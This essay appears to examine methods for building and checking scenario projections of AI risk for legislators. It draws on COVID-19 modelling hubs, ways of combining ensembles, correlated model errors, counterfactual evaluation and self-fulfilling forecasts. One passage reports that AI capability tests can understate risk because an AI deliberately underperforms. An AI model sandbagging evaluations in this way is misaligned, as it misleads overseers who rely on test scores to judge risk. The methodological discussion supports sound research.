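Experts who answer every cell can guess that the researcher expects a difference, and may adjust their answers to produce one. Murray and colleagues suspect something similar in their own study, where the human experts saw all the benchmark tasks at once, which may have encouraged steadily rising answers. A designer can check for this by having half of the panel start with the cell that has the rule and the other half with the cell that does not. If the first answers of the two halves differ much less than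 each expert's own two answers do, the comparison itself may be creating part of the effect. The check needs a fairly large panel because it compares first answers from different people.

Each extra cell also takes the experts' time. With two policies, the 50 ransomware estimates would become 100. The designer can avoid most of the extra estimates by asking the experts again only about the factors the policy could change.

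### Combining several teams

Modelling hubs follow a sequence that AI researchers could use with few changes. The organisers write a common specification, the teams produce first projections independently, everyone meets to compare them, the teams revise, and the organisers combine the results into an ensemble.

The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub shows how detailed a specification has to be. For its second round, in June 2022, the organisers and a European health agency agreed on four scenarios, a shared set of key assumptions, standard data and a start date of July 24, after which no team could use new data. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports that some teams still projected the number of people with symptoms instead of reported cases, because they had not fitted their models to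 case reports. An AI specification would need at least as much detail. It would have to define the outcome, give dates for the AI capabilities in each scenario, and establish whether all teams follow a common rule for how developers react to the policy or each team uses its own judgment.

Participants should give their first answers independently, because people tend to move toward a confident colleague's view. The meeting that follows is mainly for finding differences in definitions. For example, one team might project 40 attacks a year and another 400 because the second team counted every company hit by the same malware as a separate attack. The teams should then agree on one definition and both run their models again. If the gap comes from different views of how quickly criminals adopt AI, the organisers should keep it, because a legislator needs to know about it.

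The projection also depends on how the results are combined. Suppose one team expects 80 to 120 attacks and another expects 280 to 320. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 180 to 220, which neither team thinks likely. Pooling the two distributions gives a range from roughly 85 to 315 with a gap in the middle, which shows that the teams disagree. Averaging the ends makes sense if each team's figure is a noisy measurement of the same thing. If the teams have rival theories, one of which may be right, pooling represents the uncertainty better.

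### What summaries leave out

Hubs usually ask teams to summarize their projections for each week, for example with the median and 22 other quantiles. A quantile is the value that a given share of the runs, such as 5 or 10 percent, fall below. Summaries take up less space than full runs, and teams whose models don't produce simulations can submit them. But they don't show how a run's value in one week relates to its value in the next.

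In an invented example, a model has two equally likely paths for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals. In one version, either 10 attacks happen in the spring and none in the autumn, or the reverse. In another, either 10 happen in each season or none happen at all. The seasonal summaries are identical because both versions give each season an even chance of 0 or 10 attacks. But the yearly total is always 10 in the first version, and either 0 or 20 in the second. A government with enough emergency staff for 12 attacks a year would always have enough in the first version, but would have an even chance of running out in the second.

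The European hub switched to collecting individual paths in mid-2022, asking for up to 100 from each model for each projection. Sherratt and colleagues analysed 5,920 paths from five teams. In 10 percent of them, the total for the projection period exceeded the previous year's total, a figure they could not have obtained from weekly quantiles. The pooled distribution also had a long upper tail, which taking the median across the teams' quantiles did not represent well.

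Separate summaries for each scenario also hide the effect of a policy, because they don't show which run with the policy corresponds to which run without it. Lu and Srivastava (2022) offer a partial remedy in *Robust Scenario Interpretation from Multi-model Prediction Efforts*. They assume every unknown condition pushes the outcome in the same direction in both scenarios, so the worst run in one corresponds to the worst run in the other. The analyst can then estimate the policy's effect by subtracting values of the same rank.

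| Attacks per year (invented) | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 40 | 160 |
| With the rule | 30 | 130 |
| Same-rank difference | 10 | 30 |

Without the assumption, a run with 40 attacks might be paired with one that has 130, and the rule could appear to add 90 attacks. The researchers recognise that the assumption is strong, so they measure how far the ranks disagree before the two scenarios separate, when the ranks should still match, and relax the assumption by widening the interval by that amount.

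This would be risky for AI policies because some conditions, such as how easily developers can move their riskiest models in-house, matter only once a rule exists. These conditions could rearrange the ranks under the rule but would not show up in the period before it begins. AI teams would do better to submit matching runs from the start, labeled to show which share sampled values. For a panel of 30 experts and four cells, that would be only 120 lines.

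### Models that share their inputs

Several models are worth having because reasonable people would structure them differently, and structure alone can change the projected risk tenfold. Suppose two defences each stop 90 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, 1 percent of attacks get past both, but if any attacker who can beat one can also beat the other, 10 percent do.

Nobody has settled which structure is best for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts and find no consensus on the state of the art, although the European Union's code of practice tells developers to use state-of-the-art methods. They compare SaferAI's approach of estimating chosen scenarios with another leading proposal, which uses a Bayesian network (a diagram of conditional probabilities) to set risk thresholds. They regard the two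 proposals' strengths as complementary and draw on five research traditions, none of which they consider sufficient alone. They list the use of multiple models among the open questions, so the report supports trying several models more than it shows how to combine them.

The field is also small. Four of the workshop report's eleven authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so the report is not an outside assessment of the SaferAI method. Modelling teams would probably use many of the same benchmarks and incident reports, and invite some of the same experts. Their models could then agree because of this overlap, even if they were wrong.

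If n models have errors with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two have correlation c, the average of the models has the variance

s²[1 + (n − 1)c] / n.

If each model's error has a standard deviation of s = 10 and the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 4.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five models reduces it only to 9.2, and averaging a hundred only to 9.0. Correlation between models therefore makes the ensemble look more certain than it is. When the designer compares two policies within the same model, however, correlation helps her, because the errors they share cancel when she takes the difference.

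Murray and colleagues point out that tests may understate what AI can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the AI deliberately performed badly. Every risk model that uses the test scores without correcting for this would underestimate the risk, and agreement between the models would not reveal the error.

How much this harms a policy comparison depends on where the error enters. Suppose every model assumes half the true number of attackers. If a rule reduces attacks from 200 to 120, the models will show a fall from 100 to 60. The percentage reduction is correct, and the rule still looks better than no rule, but the models show 40 attacks prevented instead of 80, which could matter once the legislator considers the rule's cost. An error about how many dangerous capabilities reviewers catch is worse, because it has little effect on the cell without compulsory review,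 so almost none of it cancels when the two cells are compared.

Organisers can find out whether they need more models or more experts by swapping inputs between teams. Two models each run once with estimates from panel A and once with estimates from panel B, and the panels share no members. The results might look like this.

| Points of risk that the rule removes (invented) | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
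| Causal model | 8 | 3 |
| Bayesian network | 9 | 4 |

Changing the model shifts the answer by 1 point, while changing the panel shifts it by 5, so a third model using the same two panels would add little. The organisers should instead find out why the panels disagree, and spend the remaining budget on a third panel or on evidence that doesn't come from a panel, such as a trial that counts the dangerous capabilities that reviewers can find in 30 days.

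## Checking projections whose scenarios never happen

Suppose a team projects 100 AI-enabled attacks on hospitals next year if software makers take 10 days to fix a typical flaw, and 200 if they take 40 days. Fixes turn out to take 20 days, and 150 attacks happen. Both projections missed by 50, but neither scenario came true, so the team cannot tell from this whether its model is any good.

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate two causes of a miss. The world may not have followed the scenario, or the model may have been wrong about what would happen in that scenario. The observed miss is the sum of the two:

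projection − what happened = (projection − what would have happened in the scenario) + (what would have happened in the scenario − what happened).

Suppose somebody could know that there would have been 130 attacks with 10-day repairs and 230 with 40-day repairs.

| Scenario | Projected | Would have happened | Happened | Model error | Effect of different conditions | Observed miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
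| 10-day repairs | 100 | 130 | 150 | −30 | −20 | −50 |
| 40-day repairs | 200 | 230 | 150 | −30 | +80 | +50 |

The model was 30 attacks too low in both scenarios, although its projection for the 40-day scenario appeared 50 too high when compared with actual events. The model's error can also cancel out the effect of the difference between a scenario and actual conditions. A projection of 150 for the 40-day scenario would have matched events exactly, yet it would have been 80 too low for the conditions the scenario described.

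The model still correctly estimated that 10-day repairs would prevent 100 more attacks than 40-day repairs, because its error was the same for both and cancelled out. A model may also be accurate for the conditions that occurred but badly wrong about the others, and therefore wrong about the policy's effect.

### How the COVID-19 hub's projections turned out

The largest check of this kind is *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, in which Howerton and colleagues, many of them from the hub, examined 14 of the hub's first 16 rounds. They first checked whether the scenario assumptions "bracketed" reality, meaning that the true value fell between an axis's two levels. They had data to check 19 of the 28 axes, and 14 of those 19 bracketed reality for most of the period. Most of the other nine concerned either social distancing, for which they found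 no good compliance data, or the properties of hypothetical variants.

The assumptions also stopped holding in half of the rounds, when a variant that the designers had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

To test the models, Howerton and colleagues kept only the projections whose conditions resembled what happened. They dropped every week after an unanticipated variant accounted for more than half of national infections, which removed a fifth of the weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to the data on vaccination and variants, or two if the data could not separate them. This left 31 percent of all scenario-week combinations.

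A 95 percent interval should contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. A typical single model's intervals contained it only about 40 percent of the time, which would be a serious fault in a planning tool. The hub corrected much of this by combining the models, which raised the figure to about 80 percent.

The evaluators also used a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. For a 95 percent interval from l to u and an outcome y above it, the score is

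(u − l) + (2 / 0.05)(y − u),

and lower is better. If 210 people go to hospital, an interval from 100 to 200 scores 100 + 40 × 10 = 500, while one from 80 to 220 scores only its width, 140. The full score is a weighted average over 11 intervals and the error of the median. This table divides the hub's score by that of two alternatives, so a number below 1 means that the hub did better.

| Outcome | Assuming that current numbers continue | Forecasts made four weeks ahead |
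|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospitalisations | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The hub's projections did worse than the four-week forecasts, but the forecasters had newer data for most of the period. The hub had an advantage too, because the evaluators waited until the outcome was known and then picked the scenarios closest to it. The hub was also poor at predicting changes in trend. Its median projection identified only 24 percent of the periods in which numbers rose, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

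The worst failure came with the Delta variant in summer 2021. In Round 6, vaccination and how easily Delta spread both fell within the range the designers had assumed, but the models still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer.

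Whether this miss counts as a model error depends partly on how the scenarios were defined. If the designers had made fading protection a scenario axis, the same miss might have counted as a wrong scenario. Designers should therefore say in advance which assumptions belong to the scenario and which to the model.

The evaluation has two further limits. The scenarios closest to what happened should have scored best if the models were sound and the evaluators had picked the right scenarios, but they did so in only 57 percent of comparisons. Some projections were apparently right for the wrong reasons. The evaluators also did not try to test the projected differences between policies. For example, the Round 14 projections did well against later data, but that does not confirm the projected benefit of recommending boosters to all adults.

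### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

Two years later, Howerton and Lessler, who had both worked on that evaluation, advised against its method in most cases. The method assumes that the gap between the closest scenario and reality doesn't affect the results, and nobody knows how small the gap must be for that to hold. A strict limit on the gap may leave nothing to evaluate, but if the limit is loose, the designers' mistakes about conditions are counted as the model's errors. Howerton and Lessler describe two alternatives, both of which use differences in conditions between places.

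| Method | What the evaluator does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Closest scenario | Compares events with the scenario that came nearest to them | A scenario so close that the remaining gap does not matter |
| Modelling the errors | Reruns each model under the conditions that occurred in each place, then fits a curve showing how its error changes with those conditions | Models that someone can rerun honestly, and conditions unrelated to the models' errors |
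| Estimating the missing outcomes | Fits a curve to the real outcomes across places, reads off what would have happened in each scenario, and compares this with the projection | Good data on whatever else affects the outcome |

They tested all three in a simulated epidemic across 50 places, where they could calculate what would have happened in every scenario. The projections assumed that either 30 or 50 percent of people were vaccinated, and the true share in each place fell between the two. Each projection model's estimate of how fast the disease spread was off by an amount that varied from place to place.

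The closest-scenario method gave biased estimates of the models' errors in both scenarios, while the other two methods came much closer to the true errors. A statistical test could not distinguish the estimated distribution of errors from the true one in 14 of 20 comparisons for modelling the errors, and in 10 of 20 for estimating the missing outcomes. Estimating the missing outcomes required knowing how fast the disease spread in each place, because the estimates varied far too much without that information. Howerton and Lessler still generally prefer this approach because it can use established methods for inferring causes, but they recommend using both approaches where possible.

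The test conditions were favorable because the evaluators in the simulation had perfect data and the projection models had nearly the same structure as the true one. The experiment did not include the kind of error that a model of AI risk would have if it omitted an entire route of attack.

### Scoring all the scenarios together

*Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) combines all four scenarios into one distribution, which avoids having to choose the closest one. At each percentile, it takes the median of the four scenarios' values, which is the average of the middle two. If the 95th percentiles are 100, 200, 400 and 900 hospitalisations, the combined 95th percentile is 300. It then scores the combined distribution like a forecast.

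They applied this method to ten of the hub's rounds. In Round 12, on Omicron, the combined 95 percent interval contained the outcome 94 percent of the time. When they merged each model's scenarios separately in the same way, the intervals for individual models contained it 19 to 86 percent of the time. The method also did well in most other rounds. The exceptions were the two Delta rounds, in which even the pessimistic scenarios were too low. A poor score is useful for detecting a problem, but it does not show whether the scenarios or the models need fixing.

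Bay and colleagues call the method's performance "comparable or superior" to the four-week forecasts, but in their results for deaths, its typical scores were 36 to 42 percent worse than the combined four-week forecast's. Those scores were 6 to 13 percent better than those of a baseline that repeated recent numbers. The evaluation still relies partly on hindsight, because they dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over.

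A more basic problem for policy comparisons is that swapping the labels "with the rule" and "without the rule" would reverse the rule's projected effect without changing the combined distribution or its score. Bay and colleagues therefore advise leaving out scenarios that exist only to compare policies, or giving them suitable weights. In the legislator's table, an evaluator could wait to see whether Congress passes the American AI Security Act, then combine only the two cells that match the outcome. If it passes, the 2 percent for slow growth in hacking skill and the 12 percent for fast growth would average to 7 percent.

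### Preparing AI scenarios for a later check

Nobody appears to have applied these methods to projections of frontier AI risk. Most of the preparation has to happen before the projections are made. Howerton and Lessler recommend writing the evaluation plan while designing the scenarios, partly so that nobody can later choose assumptions that make the models look good.

The axes should be quantities that someone will be able to measure. "Hacking skill grows fast" is too vague to measure. A much better version is "the length of hacking task that the best model completes half the time doubles every four months, on a fixed version of a named test", provided the test includes tasks hard enough to last the whole period. Designers should also record the fixed assumptions in measurable terms, since each is in effect an axis with a single level.

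Designers should also archive the model, with its code, data and sampled values, so that another team can rerun it under the conditions that occurred. Human experts are harder to question again, because they cannot forget what has happened since. Designers can instead ask them at the start for the risk at several points along each axis, then draw a curve through the answers. If repairs later take 20 days, they can read the panel's projection off the curve. If designers use a language model to simulate experts, they can question it again years later, because a stored copy contains no news from after its training. They must have kept the model itself, though, since a company may withdraw a model it hosts.

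Often there will be no variation between places to compare. There is only one Congress, and a frontier model that goes on sale is available almost everywhere at once, so neither of the methods that rely on such variation would work on the final outcome of a federal law on pre-release review. Hospitals do differ in how quickly they install security patches, so an evaluator could compare thousands of them, adjusting for the possibility that hospitals expecting attacks patch faster.

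Checking intermediate outcomes is more promising. Suppose the projections assumed that reviewers catch 60 percent of dangerous capabilities. In the first year the reviewers find 6, and outsiders later find 14 that the reviewers missed. The true share is probably about 30 percent, or lower if some remain undiscovered. If the benefit of review is proportional to this share, the 8 points that the legislator expected with fast growth in hacking skill shrink to 4, which is less than the 5 she needed to justify the drawbacks. She might therefore want to amend the law long before anyone could count billion-dollar attacks.

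The last link, from missed capabilities to catastrophe, may never be properly tested. Suppose two teams agree that the risk of a huge attack is 20 percent without the act. One thinks the act lowers it to 12 percent, and the other thinks it has no effect. The act passes and no attack happens. Someone who initially thought the teams equally likely to be right should now put the chance that the first is right at 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.80), or 52 percent. If an attack happens instead, that chance falls to 38 percent. Neither result comes close to settling the disagreement, so a report should mark such estimates as untested even if every intermediate outcome matched its projection.

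### When a projection changes the outcome

The methods so far assume that publishing a projection does not affect what happens. Suppose instead that the risk of a major attack is 10 percent if nobody takes precautions, and that people who hear a projection take precautions that remove a share of the risk equal to five times the announced figure. If analysts announce a risk p, the resulting risk is

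R(p) = 10% × (1 − 5p).

| Announced risk | Share of risk removed | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 6.7% | 33% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |

The only announcement that comes true is the fixed point, where p = R(p). Here, p = 0.10 − 0.5p, so p is about 6.7 percent.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the announcement. If the announced and resulting risks both range from 0 to 1, the graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two risks are equal.

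If the response to a forecast changes in jumps, there may be no forecast that stays accurate after people respond to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

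Jumps are more likely when the outcome depends on a few frontier developers, each of which either pauses or carries on, than when it depends on millions of people, as in an epidemic. But an analyst who is unsure what would make each developer pause may still expect a smooth response on average.

#### Voluntary caution in epidemics

Epidemic modellers can include this kind of reaction directly. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, simulate a city of a million people in which a language model plays the mayor and sets restrictions on businesses. In one version, people also protect themselves when cases rise, which multiplies the rate of transmission by

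1 / (1 + 0.0005C),

where C is the number of cases reported the day before. At 2,000 cases a day, transmission halves without any order from the mayor. Cases stayed much lower in this version under all four types of mayor that they tried. But as cases fell, people relaxed, which made the mayor's job more complicated.

The lower case numbers follow from the formula, so they are not evidence of how strongly real people react, though the formula does come from earlier models that researchers had validated. The COVID-19 hub's record provides a little indirect support, since its evaluators name changed behaviour as one likely reason the hub underestimated the Delta wave. But they did not measure how much it contributed, and they lacked good data on distancing. Delta was also not an example of people heeding a warning, which would have made the wave smaller than projected.

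The people in this simulation react to daily counts of reported cases. A rare AI catastrophe may have no such count, so developers and governments may have to react to projections instead. Published projections would then be more influential and harder to check.

#### Why a heeded warning looks wrong

Suppose analysts warn of 100 attacks on hospitals, the hospitals install backup systems, and 50 attacks succeed. Critics will say the analysts exaggerated. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same confusion in prediction markets. When a market gives an outcome an 85 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the price may have been wrong, or it may have prompted the other side to mobilise. The paper discusses the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election, but concedes that these cases do not prove the second explanation.

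Analysts could use this explanation to excuse any false alarm. They can prevent this by stating beforehand which precautions they expect and how to measure them. If the hospitals installed no more backup systems than usual, the projected risk was probably too high.

Announcing the fixed point would make the forecast accurate, but in the example it would leave the risk at 6.7 percent, whereas announcing 10 percent would lower it to 5. Accuracy can be a poor goal in other ways too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can match the frequencies they help bring about and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

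Paying experts for accuracy does not fix this. A common scheme, the Brier score, penalises them by the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the example, the expected penalty is

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.1 − 0.7p + 2p²,

which is lowest at p = 17.5 percent. An expert who wanted the best score would announce 17.5 percent while expecting the announcement to cut the risk to 1.25 percent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that, for yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point if the expert's influence is limited. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, they show that this is impossible.

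#### Stating the response

A simpler remedy for a scenario projection is to make the response one of its conditions. In the distancing example, "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general if the conditions capture every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome, and if nothing else influences both the conditions and the outcome. The earlier warning would become "The risk is 10 percent if hospitals keep their present defences, and 5 percent if four in five of them have tested backups by June" (the second condition is also invented).

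Analysts should say who they expect to read the projection, which precautions each scenario assumes, and whether the developers' reaction rules already include a reaction to the projection itself. A detailed account of how to disable hospitals might also teach criminals to do it, and the risk could then exceed 10 percent even with the hospitals' defences unchanged. If the analysts cannot rule this out, they should publish less detail or add the attackers' knowledge to the scenario's conditions.

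Even with conditional projections, experts whose pay depends on a score have a reason to misstate their estimates, because only one condition will come true. Suppose an expert believes the act would lower the risk from 20 to 17 percent, and Congress will pass it only for a reduction of at least 5 points. If she answers honestly, the act fails and her expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she claims that the risk without the act is 25 percent, the act passes, nobody can test that claim, and her expected penalty falls to 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.14. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules have this weakness in general. One of their solutions is to tie part of the expert's reward to the decision maker's outcome. For a small panel, it may be easier to pay a flat fee and publish each expert's reasons, so that others can challenge the 25 percent before the vote.
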